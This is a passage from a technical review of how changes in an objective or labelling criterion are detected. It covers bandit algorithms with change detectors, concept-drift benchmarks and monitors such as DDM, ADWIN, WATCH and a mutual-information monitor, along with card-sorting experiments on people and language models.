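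Rarely trying options that seem inferior is the right behaviour if nothing ever changes, but it makes an algorithm slow to notice when one of them becomes the best. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) explains a result that Aurélien Garivier and Eric Moulines proved about this tradeoff. If an algorithm's regret over T rounds is R when nothing changes, there is a similar problem with at most two changes where its regret is at least a constant times T/R. The smaller R is, the larger this lower bound.

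### Algorithms that restart themselves

Several algorithms combine UCB with forced exploration and a change detector for each option. When a detector raises an alarm, the algorithm discards old results and learns again.

*A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) introduced CUSUM-UCB, which runs a separate CUSUM change detector for each option. An option's first results set its baseline, and the detector then checks for a rise or fall of at least a chosen size. An alarm resets only that option.

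M-UCB compares the two halves of a sliding window of recent results from an option. If their totals differ by more than a threshold, it resets every option. Cao, Wen and colleagues (2018) present it in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*.

GLR-klUCB, from Besson and colleagues, uses the generalised likelihood ratio. It tries every possible change point in an option's history and checks whether two different averages fit much better than one. It also explores more after each restart, so unlike the other two algorithms, it doesn't require the number of changes in advance.

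All three have a regret bound that matches the square-root limit up to a logarithmic factor, provided the changes are large enough and far enough apart. The guarantee for CUSUM-UCB is in doubt because Besson and colleagues found mistakes in its proof. They also compared the algorithms in simulations, using klUCB as the learner in each. The table shows one problem with three options and 100,000 rounds, in which all the success rates changed at the same four points.

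| Algorithm | Average regret | Average number of restarts |
|---|---|---|
| klUCB told when each change happens | 127 | 4 |
| GLR-klUCB, resetting all options | 989 | 4 |
| CUSUM version | 1,249 | 12.1 |
| klUCB on a sliding window of recent results | 1,258 | 0 |
| klUCB without a detector | 2,425 | 0 |
| M-UCB version | 7,726 | 0.4 |

The CUSUM version resets one option at a time, so four changes in three options call for 12 restarts, and it averaged 12.1. The M-UCB version missed most of the changes. Both depend on settings the user has to choose. When the researchers set the CUSUM version to look for smaller changes, it averaged 38.5 restarts, many of them false alarms. In a second problem, where only one option changed at a time, GLR-klUCB averaged 2.8 restarts for four changes, and the sliding window had slightly lower regret. A sliding window discards old results at a fixed rate, which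 lets it adapt to a change but not detect one.

Forced exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Across thousands of random problems with 20,000 rounds, GLR-klUCB had an average regret of 611 with the standard amount of forced exploration, while klUCB without a detector had 515. With a tenth as much forced exploration, GLR-klUCB's regret fell to 252. In some of these problems, the best option may never have changed.

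### What the experiments say about detection

Low regret is weak evidence that an algorithm has detected anything. Cao and colleagues tested M-UCB on click rates for six Yahoo news articles and found that its regret was at least 50% lower than that of five other algorithms. But every change in those rates was smaller than 10 percentage points. With the published settings, M-UCB raises an alarm only if the click rates in the two halves of its window differ by about 27 points, so it would almost never have restarted. Its advantage must have come mostly from how it learns between restarts.

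Liu and colleagues also used Yahoo data. With five articles, the regret of CUSUM-UCB grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power of 0.69, while the regret of three methods that forget at a fixed rate or restart on a schedule grew linearly. With 100 articles, the exponent for CUSUM-UCB rose to 0.85. The researchers describe the detectors as "hungry for samples", and each one received a smaller share of the results when there were more articles.

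Huang and colleagues counted how many changes were detected in simulations with five options and 100,000 rounds. When changes came about 10,000 rounds apart, their best combination of learner and detector detected 8.5 of 9.6 changes on average. When changes came about 32 rounds apart, no combination detected more than 6%. The average delay was about 25 rounds, but this covers only detected changes, and the detectors also used results from the learner's own choices.

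In runs of ten million rounds with about 126 changes, the system caught an average of 121.8 changes with forced exploration and 120.9 without it. Average regret rose from 20,729 to 22,260 when forced exploration was switched off, but with only 20 runs and large variation between them, that difference could be due to chance. Forced exploration matters most in cases like the long reply, where the only change is in an option the system has abandoned, and makes little difference when a change also affects an option in regular use.

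Later methods try to detect changes with less exploration. *Diminishing Exploration* (2024) and *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) gradually reduce exploration after each restart, which avoids unnecessary exploration during long stable periods but slows detection when those periods end. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) selects which options to probe. If ten numbers describe each option and success depends on them in a simple way, ten well-chosen probes can reveal a change that affects any of 100 options. The method then runs extra probes on the options whose results already suggest a change.

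In runs of 50,000 rounds, this cut the average delay from 1,624 rounds to 1,030 and raised the number of detected changes from 5.1 to 6.3 out of 9.3. Regret hardly changed. In runs of a million rounds, the delay fell from 7,482 to 3,288 and regret fell by 13%. These delays also exclude missed changes.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested gradual drift in three kinds of problem. Restarting after an alarm worked better than giving recent results more weight when the drift was slow, even though the weighting method was given the true amount of drift. When the drift was fast, weighting worked better in two of the three.

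### From a changed reward to its cause

Even if a bandit algorithm detects the improvement in long replies, it doesn't identify the cause. The shop may have adopted a new rule, or customers may have begun to read long messages. Reinforcement learning also models how actions affect what happens next, so it offers more ways to separate these explanations.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, identify five components that can change:

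- the situations in which the agent starts
- what it can observe
- how its chosen actions are carried out
- how the environment responds
- how the environment assigns rewards

For the refund shop, a change in starting situations is input drift, a change in the environment's response is outcome drift, and a change in the reward mechanism can be a criterion change. When three standard learning algorithms were tested in a simulated grid world, their ranking depended on which component changed.

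A test of stationarity checks whether one fixed process could have produced both the earlier and the later data. An agent with complete records could test the environment's response and the reward separately. It would test the environment's response by comparing what followed the same action in the same situation at different times. It would test the reward by comparing the rewards given when the situation, action and result were all the same. The refund shop does this when it compares verdicts on cases with the same request, reply and outcome.

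As in the shop's comparison, anything missing from the records, such as a customer's tone, could look like a new reward rule. The agent's own learning also changes the data, because the agent reaches different situations as its behaviour changes. Wibowo and colleagues warn that such a difference doesn't by itself mean that the environment has changed. In their experiments, they knew which component had changed because they had changed it themselves. They leave identifying an unknown source of change from interaction data to future research.

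### Inferring new goals from people's choices

Sometimes the agent receives no reward signal but can watch people act. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain their actions. To detect a changed goal, a monitor can compare how well the old goal and a new one explain recent choices.

The property reader in Gama and colleagues' example buys a house and starts planning holidays. Suppose the news site offers a choice between an article on flats and one on holiday homes. The reader picks the article on flats 80% of the time while looking for a flat, but only 20% of the time after the purchase. Each choice is therefore four times as likely under one goal as under the other. With one false alarm per 10,000 choices, the first-order delay in detecting the change is about 11 choices.

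Detection is that fast only when the reader can choose between both kinds of article. A site that has learned the old goal may offer almost nothing but articles on flats. If only 5% of visits include both kinds, it takes about 220 visits to collect 11 informative choices. Meanwhile, the reader would keep clicking on articles about flats because the site offers little else, and the site could count those clicks as evidence for the old goal.

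The inference also relies on a model of how goals lead to actions, and in the calculation above only the reader's goal changes. But a reader who still wants a flat might choose holiday articles because the articles on flats have become repetitive, or because a new page layout makes those articles harder to find. Orphanides raised the same difficulty about the Fed, whose interest rates seemed to reflect different aims when analysts used information that policymakers had not had. A monitor can allow for changes in information and available options only if somebody has recorded them.

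### Cases that never get a verdict

A bank's repayment records cover only the applicants its model approved. Suppose the bank starts counting a loan as in default after 90 days without payment instead of 60. It can apply the new definition to the loans it made, but not to the applicants it refused, some of whom would now count as good customers.

Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 applicants a month because it expects 20% of them to default, but under the new definition only 8% would. If it approved 2% of them at random, it would get 20 informative loans a month. With the same false-alarm limit as before, it would need results from about 167 loans to detect the change, and making that many would take more than eight months. It would then have to wait for those loans to run long enough to show who pays. This is forced exploration again, but with expensive trials and slow results.

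Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes how a diagnostic test can affect whether a patient gets a biopsy that would settle the diagnosis. If doctors order few biopsies after negative tests, they find few of the cases the test missed.

### When acting on a prediction changes the result

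Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that people later use to check it, an effect researchers call performativity. Suppose a model predicts that 40 of 100 patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors arrange early follow-up appointments, and only 20 patients return to hospital. The model appears to have overestimated the risk, but 40 might have returned without the appointments.

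Feng and colleagues studied how to monitor such a model. They considered three standards:

- the model's positive and negative predictions are right often enough on average
- they are right often enough within each chosen group of patients
- the predicted risks are not too extreme for any kind of patient

They tested each standard with two sources of data. In one, doctors chose who got a follow-up appointment, and in the other, the choice was partly random, with odds that favoured the model's recommendation. A seventh, naive monitor checked average accuracy without correcting for the doctors' decisions.

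For the first two standards, the monitors correct for treatment decisions by weighting patients' results. If a patient had a 10% chance of receiving the treatment they got, their result counts ten times. When doctors choose freely, the monitoring team has to estimate these chances and assume that the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. The correction fails if doctors always treat certain patients the same way. This becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate, because doctors have more reason to follow it. The third standard needs no weights, because it compares each patient's result with the risk predicted for the treatment they received.

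The researchers simulated a sudden rise in the risk of readmission after 500 patients, and limited false alarms to 10% over 4,000 patients. The naive monitor was the fastest when risk rose for everyone, partly because treatment had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy before the change. In some other settings it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that corrected for treatment, those using the third standard were consistently the most likely to detect the change. However, they can also raise an alarm over a small group for whom the model was never accurate, even if nothing has changed.

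Randomising who got a follow-up appointment sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with an appointment, and slowed it when the risk changed for those without one. In the simulation, doctors left most patients without an appointment, so randomising produced more data on patients with one and less on patients without. The bandit algorithms also collect more data on rare choices and less on common ones when they force exploration.

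These simulations changed the patients' outcomes but kept the definition of success fixed. Feng and colleagues also list a case where the prediction affects the judgement itself. Hospitals may be more likely to readmit a patient from the emergency department if the model has marked that patient as high-risk. The readmission then appears to confirm the prediction, although a doctor who had not seen it might have sent the patient home.

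### When the system has changed what people want

A system can also change the criterion by changing its users. Suppose the news site promotes holiday homes for months, and readers who wanted only a flat come to want a holiday home as well. A monitor that tracks their choices could correctly detect that their wishes had changed. But no one could tell from the site's records whether it had followed those wishes or shaped them, because its recommendations and the readers' clicks would have changed together.

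The site could create a comparison group by choosing 1,000 readers at random and showing them articles without the promotion. If interest in holiday homes rises from 20% to 30% in this group and from 20% to 50% among 1,000 other readers, the promotion accounts for about 20 points of the increase, with a standard error of about two points. Without a comparison group, the site could not separate the promotion's effect from other causes, even with more data from readers who saw the promotion. The estimate is too low if those readers influence the comparison group.

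A success rate can be especially misleading here. If the refund assistant answers slowly for long enough, customers may come to expect slow answers and stop minding them. More of them then report being satisfied, so a monitor for falling satisfaction raises no alert. This is a real criterion change, but the service has not improved, and a customer from the previous year would still be dissatisfied with it.

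With a good comparison group, a monitor could establish that people's wishes had changed and estimate how much of the change the system had caused. It could not determine whether the system should serve the new wishes or the old ones. Before an alarm can lead to the right response, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts, and from what point in time. If the shop retrains the assistant on the latest satisfaction scores without making that decision, it accepts whatever standard its customers have learned from the assistant.

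## Tests on data streams with a known change point

The records of a live system rarely show when its objective changed, so researchers usually can't use them to measure how late an alarm came. Instead, they test detectors on streams of cases with a known change point, either because they planted the change or because somebody documented it. They count the false alarms, the missed changes, and the number of cases between each change and the alarm that correctly detects it.

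### How researchers score the alarms

A test needs a deadline, because a detector that raises alarms often enough will always raise one eventually after the change. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, count the first alarm between the change point and the deadline as a detection. Further alarms before the deadline are repeats and carry no penalty. All other alarms are false. The overall score is

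share of changes detected × (1 − share of alarms that are false) × (1 − average delay / deadline)

If a detector catches 8 of 10 changes, raises 2 false alarms, and uses an average of a quarter of the allowed time, its score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48.

When a change is gradual, the result depends on whether the deadline for detecting it is counted from the start or the end of the change. Suppose a change takes 2,000 cases to complete and the deadline is 1,000 cases. Iovine and colleagues count from the start, so an alarm 1,500 cases after the change begins is scored as both a miss and a false alarm. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* counts from the end, so the same alarm is scored as correct.

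Other studies retrain the model after every alarm and measure how accurate it becomes. That accuracy depends on both the quality of the detector and the model's ability to recover, so a detector that raised alarms at random could do well if frequent retraining helped.

### The detectors in common use

The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) reports that the most widely used detectors monitor a model's behaviour or performance, typically its errors. For the refund assistant, an error would be a case that reviewers judge to be a failure.

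The drift detection method (DDM) tracks the error rate since monitoring began and records its lowest level. It raises an alarm when the rate climbs about three standard deviations above that level. If the shop's failure rate doubles from 10% to 20% after 1,000 judgements, DDM raises an alarm about 240 judgements later, ignoring chance variation. If the rate doubles after 10,000 judgements, the alarm takes about 640 more, because the new failures are averaged with more old cases.

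ADWIN (adaptive windowing) avoids this by discarding old data. It keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it in two at many points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part and raises an alarm.

The Page–Hinkley test is a variant of CUSUM. It adds up how far each result lies above the running average, minus a small allowance, and raises an alarm when the total rises more than a set threshold above its lowest value so far.

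Other detectors compare only the inputs, not the results. One of these, D3, trains a classifier to tell older inputs from newer ones. If the classifier succeeds, the inputs have changed. Like any detector that monitors only inputs, D3 can't detect a new criterion if the inputs stay the same.

Such a classifier can still raise false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran a similar one for 30 simulated days on census records that did not change. It raised an alarm on an average of 3 days with 50 records a day and 0.4 days with 200. The population stability index, a comparison of histograms that credit analysts often use, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records and on 1.6 days with 200. The classifier's low false-alarm rate came with missed detections. When Singh gradually increased the ages in the records by up to 20 years, it raised alarms on at most 46% of the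 days after the change began.

### Alarms for harmful changes only

A change can be statistically clear and still too small to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, let the user set a tolerance, and their test raises an alarm when

lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the old error rate + tolerance

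The lower bound is anytime-valid, so the user can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The test needs verdicts, but they can arrive late or cover only some cases.

In the researchers' simulations, estimating the old error rate from 1,000 cases added about 2.5 percentage points to the upper bound. With the same allowance and a tolerance of 5 points, the shop would get an alarm only once its failure rate was clearly above 17.5%. A rise from 10% to 12% would rightly not trigger it. The test would need more than 1,000 judgements to confirm a rise to 20%.

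That assumes the rise comes at the start of deployment. The basic test averages over the whole period since deployment, so if the rise came after 10,000 judgements, the average would take another 30,000 to pass 17.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at every observation, as e-detectors do, but that controls only the average run length.

They also trained a neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones. With a tolerance of 10 points, only geometrically shifted digits consistently triggered the alarm, although a person would arguably find this distortion the mildest. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them hurt the network's performance much less.

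The test doesn't identify the cause of the extra errors. It would also miss a new criterion whose effects cancel out in the average.

### Conformal p-values

Another approach measures how unusual each new case is. For example, if a model predicts the chance that a case will be a success, the case's strangeness score can be the gap between the prediction and the verdict. The conformal p-value of a new case is the share of all cases so far, including the new one, that score at least as high as it does, with ties broken at random. If 4 of 100 cases have higher scores than the new one, its p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05.

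As long as the order of the cases carries no information, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bettor can test this by staking all their money on low p-values, for example with a bet that multiplies the money by 1.5 − p. If nothing has changed, this multiplier averages 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever turning €1 into €100 is at most 1%. If a new criterion makes the verdicts surprising and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, €1 grows to €100 in about 27 cases.

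An alarm from this test means only that the later cases differ from the earlier ones. Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, splits the evidence by calculating two p-values for each case. One compares the case only with earlier cases that have the same label, and so measures whether cases with that label have come to look different. Vovk calls that concept shift. The other p-value depends on the labels alone and measures label shift, a change in how often each label occurs. The bettor runs a separate account on each kind of p-value, and

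total evidence = evidence for concept shift × evidence for label shift

The product is itself a valid test, so the split costs nothing in false alarms.

Vovk applied the method to 9,298 images of handwritten digits in their original order. Here label shift could mean more sevens, and concept shift could mean that people had started writing sevens differently or that someone had replaced the scanner. The best earlier test, which didn't separate the two, had multiplied its money by more than 10¹⁸. With the same strangeness score, the test for concept shift multiplied its money by about 10¹⁰, mostly over the last 2,007 images, which originally formed a separate test set. The test for label shift ended with more money than the best earlier test. Other strangeness scores gave more evidence for concept shift and less for label shift, so the split depends partly on the analyst's choice of score.

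Vovk also defines concept shift differently from usual, as a change in what successes look like, P(x|y), rather than in which requests succeed, P(y|x). In the first refund example, lost parcels raised disputed deliveries from 20% to 50% of all requests and from 11% to 32% of successes. Vovk's method would count that as concept shift, even though the assistant's success rate on each kind of request and the shop's rule had not changed.

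### WATCH and its two monitors

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal p-values to separate changes in p(y|x) from changes in the inputs. Its main monitor tracks how far the model's predictions are from the correct labels. A second monitor tracks only whether the inputs look unusual. When the second monitor detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and the main monitor weights the old cases accordingly.

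If the weighting explains the new errors, the main monitor raises no alarm and nobody has to act. If both monitors detect a change, WATCH attributes the errors to inputs too different from the old ones for weighting to help. If only the main monitor detects a change, WATCH reports concept shift. When the researchers introduced one change of each kind into medical spending records, the average readings over 200 runs matched the correct diagnosis for each kind.

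This logic works less well when the objective and the customers change at the same time. If the refund shop adopted its new rule during an advertising campaign that brought in different customers, both monitors could respond, and WATCH would attribute the change to the customers.

Prinster and colleagues measured delay by planting concept shifts in three data sets and comparing WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1% in the first pair of columns, and the average run length is 20,000 in the second.

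| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas, run length 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the stricter standard, WATCH detected changes three to five times as fast. Under the looser one, it was clearly faster only on the superconductor data, though it also needed far less computing time. An ordinary conformal test without weights was about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weights do not explain the speed. The weights did reduce unnecessary alarms, which averaged 12 for WATCH and 34 for the unweighted test on slightly altered photographs that required no action. However, WATCH missed slightly more real changes.

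A 2026 revision of the paper corrected the main theorem behind the false-alarm guarantee. The original had left out the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. The researchers found the omission while using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review the theory, and it doesn't affect the experiments. Separately, the practical version of WATCH reuses the same old cases for every comparison, so its guarantee is exact only if there are enough of them to represent the old distribution perfectly.

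### A monitor with three answers

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, instead measures how well classifiers can distinguish old cases from new ones. One classifier uses only the input x, and another uses both x and the label y. If the second is more accurate, the relation between inputs and labels must have changed.

The mathematics comes from a companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026). Let Z record whether a case is old or new, with equal numbers of each. The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it splits exactly:

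I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The input term, I(Z; X), measures how much information the inputs give about the period. The label term, I(Z; Y | X), measures how much more the label gives once the input is known. Both come from the classifiers' prediction errors on held-out cases. In the lost-parcel example, with two kinds of request, the input term is about 0.05. The label term is exactly 0 because each kind of request succeeds as often as before.

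The two terms together can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, the amount needed to identify the period with certainty. If the inputs alone almost give the period away, little room remains for the label term, and a low value no longer shows that the labelling rule is unchanged. Oda's monitor therefore has three possible verdicts:

- "real" if the label term is clearly above zero, in which case engineers should retrain the model
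- "virtual" if only the input term is, in which case the model's answers are still right and reweighting may be enough
- "incomparable" if the input term exceeds 90% of ln 2, in which case engineers should collect more data

If the refund shop swapped its domestic customers for foreign ones, "incomparable" would be the correct answer. WATCH would need accurate weights in the same situation but would have almost nothing to estimate them from.

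### How the monitors compare

Oda tested seven detectors on four kinds of artificial stream, with ten runs of each kind. Each stream had 20,000 cases, and any change occurred at case 10,000. In the SEA streams a numerical threshold moves, in the STAGGER streams one logical rule replaces another, in the third kind only the inputs change, and in the fourth nothing changes. Most of the detectors don't indicate a cause, so Oda scored the response that their alarms imply, which is retraining for error-based detectors and reweighting for D3.

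| Detector | False-alarm rate | Changes missed | Correct type | Delay, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA changes | 50% | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 50% | 21–660 |
| EDDM, a variant of DDM | 100% | – | – | – |
| Page–Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 50% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | All rule changes | 50% | 1,000 |
| WATCH, Oda's version | 20% | 60% of SEA changes | 100% | 34–5,506 |
| Oda's monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 500–1,650 |

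Oda's monitor made no mistakes, but zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% per run. The trade-off for this accuracy was a delay of 500 to 1,650 cases, which would take the refund shop between 5 and 16 days at 100 judgements a day. None of the runs tested the "incomparable" verdict, because the planted input changes were too mild to trigger it.

Oda tried tuning the older detectors to raise no false alarms on unchanged streams, but this did not improve them. No DDM setting eliminated the false alarms, and Page–Hinkley eliminated them only at settings that missed every SEA change.

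The comparison with WATCH shows a clearer tradeoff between speed and reliability. On the sharp STAGGER changes, WATCH raised its alarm after 34 to 51 cases, many times faster than Oda's monitor, which waits for a block of data. On the subtler SEA changes, WATCH missed three of five and took 821 and 5,506 cases to detect the other two. It also raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams at every threshold Oda tried. These results come from a few runs of Oda's own reimplementation of WATCH, and the test gives WATCH no credit for adapting to mild changes.

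All these streams supply each label immediately, which the refund shop can't do if it waits 14 days to see whether a customer returns. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 cases, detecting a changed rule took 2,300 cases instead of 1,300. With a delay of 2,000 cases, it took 3,300. The monitor still recognised input changes as quickly as before and raised no false alarms.

Oda also measured whether identifying the type of change justifies the delay. Retraining after an alarm used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% on the STAGGER streams and from 86.7% to 91.7% on the SEA streams, but only from 89.4% to 89.6% when just the inputs had changed. A policy that followed the monitor's diagnosis got the full benefit in the first two cases and skipped retraining in the third, which saved 2,000 labels and lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. However, the saving doesn't count the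 labels the monitor needed to make the diagnosis, so an organization that pays reviewers for each label would save less.

### The ranking depends on the model

Error-based detectors detect changes only from a model's mistakes, so their results depend on the model. Iovine and colleagues tested three detectors on one artificial stream with gradual changes, using three different models. For one of them, DDM, false alarms were on average 238,456 cases apart with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, but only 1,408 cases apart with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. On a standard score that combines false alarms, delay and misses, DDM ranked first of the three detectors with naive Bayes and last with the Hoeffding tree. With a version of the tree that replaces outdated branches, DDM ranked second but missed 80% of the changes.

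A model that keeps learning can repair itself before its errors accumulate, which is good for users but hides the change from the detector.

For their main comparison, Iovine and colleagues gave every detector the same simple model, which sorts recent cases into a grid and predicts the most common label in each cell. They tested 10 detectors at their default settings on 16 data sets, with nine versions of the model for each. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most changes but was prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley and DDM raised few false alarms but responded slowly.

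The benchmark credits detectors only for detecting a drop in performance. If the refund shop relaxed its rule and more cases counted as successes, a detector built to this standard should raise no alarm, even though the criterion had changed.

Gradual changes were mostly the hardest to detect. They produce no sudden step in the error rate. At first, the new rule affects only a few cases. By the time it affects most of them, the model has learned part of it, and the detector's baseline may have absorbed some of the extra errors. In one set of tests in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), the median delay was 144 steps for an abrupt drop in how many negative cases a model got right, and 334 steps pooled over four shapes of change.

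### How planted changes differ from a new criterion

Artificial streams lack the ordinary fluctuations of real data, so *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* inserts changes into seven real data sets. One kind of change, a label swap, exchanges two labels from a random point onwards and leaves the inputs the same, much as a new labelling criterion would. Of the 14 detectors tested, SEED, STEPD and ABCD did best across the different kinds of change. For each data set, the researchers chose the detectors' settings using the other data sets, which gave considerably better results than the default settings that Iovine and colleagues used.

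But a label swap reverses every verdict in two classes, whereas the refund shop's new rule changed a quarter of verdicts, and those changes partly cancelled out in the average. The benchmark also shuffles each data set before planting the change. This is meant to remove any existing changes, but it also removes seasonal and other patterns. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework*, detectors with thresholds set on shuffled data raised alarms on 68% to 99% of runs on two real streams in their original order, with no planted change. Some of those alarms were responses to real drift, but together they would have made a planted change hard to identify. Setting the thresholds on data in its original order removed the alarms, but the detectors then missed almost every planted change.

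A few streams contain documented changes that researchers did not add to the data. One widely used set, INSECTS, comes from sensors that record flying insects at different temperatures. With Oda's monitor, both terms rose at each of five documented changes in one of these streams. The temperature changed the sensor readings but not the definition of a species.

The closest test to a changed criterion is in Oda's companion paper, which imitates a new annotation guideline by swapping the labels of two easily confused forest types in a region with 22% of the cases. Input monitors detected no change, while the label term was nine standard errors above zero. On photographs labeled by many people, the method detected random errors in 10% of the labels, but it did not detect the differences between fast and slow annotators or between more and less accurate ones, which were too small for it to measure.

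None of these tests can distinguish a new criterion from outcome drift, because the streams have no outcome apart from the label. The moving threshold in SEA could represent a stricter rule or a world in which the same input leads to a different result. Prinster and colleagues planted concept shifts by altering the recorded values for certain inputs. In the medical data, the altered values could mean that some patients' care had become more expensive or that the survey had started counting other costs.

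Oda's formula could make the distinction if the shop treated the request, the reply and the outcome together as the input. The bank's rejected refunds would then raise only the input term. If each rule always gives the same verdict on the same case, and the cases haven't changed, the label term equals ln 2 times the share of cases on which the rules disagree. For the shop's 25 changed verdicts in 100, that is 0.17. Changes in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The shop would still need records of everything its reviewers saw, and enough similar cases from both periods. A rule change that affected only 5% of verdicts would produce a label term of at most 0.035, which is much harder to tell from zero.

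## Experiments on whether people and AI agents notice a changed rule or goal

When a rule changes, people and AI agents have to notice the change, work out the new rule and start following it, whereas a statistical detector only has to raise an alarm. Psychologists have tested this ability in people since the 1940s, and AI researchers now give the same tests to language models. In newer experiments, which are closer to real work, tools stop working or users change their minds.

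### Sorting cards under a changing rule

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, participants match each new card to one of four others. The cards differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, but only one of these attributes determines the correct match at a time. Participants are told whether each match is right and have to work out the rule from that. After a run of correct matches, often ten, the rule changes without warning.

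This is a criterion change in its simplest form, since the same match now gets a different verdict. It is much easier to detect than the refund shop's new rule because every verdict is immediate and correct. Once participants know the rule, a single error proves that it has changed.

Psychologists call an error perseverative if it follows the old rule after a change. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because participants learn of the change only by getting a match wrong. An ideal participant then tries one of the other two attributes and has a 50% chance of being wrong again. If no card matches on two attributes at once, this participant makes about one perseverative error and an average of half an error of another kind after each change.

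Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave 30 healthy adults a 64-card version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. On average, participants completed 4.7 rules and made 6.9 perseverative errors, in which they kept following the old rule, and 2.8 other errors. The rule changed each time a participant completed it, so nearly five of the perseverative errors were unavoidable. Participants made only about two more than they had to.

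Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, found instead that 120 people made fewer perseverative errors (continuing to follow the old rule) than errors of other kinds. These participants seem to have had more trouble finding a rule or keeping to it than giving up the old one.

### When a failure may be bad luck

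In many reversal-learning experiments, feedback depends partly on chance. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version with 90 choices among three options. One option pays off more often than the others, and the best option changes every 15 choices. A missed reward can mean either bad luck or a changed rule. Neuroscientists use "expected uncertainty" for the known randomness of the feedback and "unexpected uncertainty" for the possibility that the rule has changed.

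The more rarely a player expects the best option to change, the more missed rewards it should take to convince them that it has. Suppose the best option pays off 80% of the time, but only 20% after another option replaces it. If changes come every 15 choices on average, a player who was sure of the best option should put the probability of a change at about 22% after one missed reward, 60% after two in a row and 87% after three. If changes come every 150 choices, the probability is only 12% after two missed rewards and doesn't pass 50% until the fourth. A player who keeps choosing the old option may therefore have good reason to think that changes are rare, like the forecasters who took years to accept the Fed's lower inflation target.

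An error in one case can also be evidence that the correct answers in other cases have changed. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) gave people and language models four made-up words, each requiring the response "left" or "right". The correct responses depended on which of two hidden contexts applied. After getting one word wrong, someone who has learned both contexts can infer that the context has switched and change their answers to the other words before getting those wrong too.

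### Why early tests of language models disagreed

Two studies from the first half of 2025 reached opposite conclusions about how well language models do at card sorting. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (De Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models got 27% to 44% of matches right, compared with 70% to 80% for people in earlier studies. Hao and colleagues reported human-level flexibility in three commercial models.

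Most of the disagreement comes from whether the models could reason before answering. The human test requires quick responses, so de Langis and colleagues had their models answer immediately. Hao and colleagues tested models both with and without reasoning first. The table shows the average number of rules each model completed in 64 cards. People averaged 4.7 rules.

| Model | Text, immediate answer | Text, step-by-step reasoning | Images, step-by-step reasoning |
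|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Without reasoning, the commercial models did badly too. In case the models had memorised the famous test, the researchers also replaced the cards with alien planets that had different orbits, atmospheres and numbers of moons, but the results hardly changed.

When the models answered without reasoning, they didn't fail mainly because they kept following old rules. In the tests by de Langis and colleagues, 31% to 50% of answers followed the previous rule, but a model picking an attribute at random would do so a third of the time. Accuracy also didn't improve the longer a rule stayed in force, which suggests that the models had never worked out the rules.

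In the experiment by Li and colleagues, four of five models beat the human participants, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, matched them. The four best models made mostly perseverative errors. This does not necessarily indicate rigidity, because the unavoidable error after each change is perseverative, so a nearly ideal player would show the same pattern.

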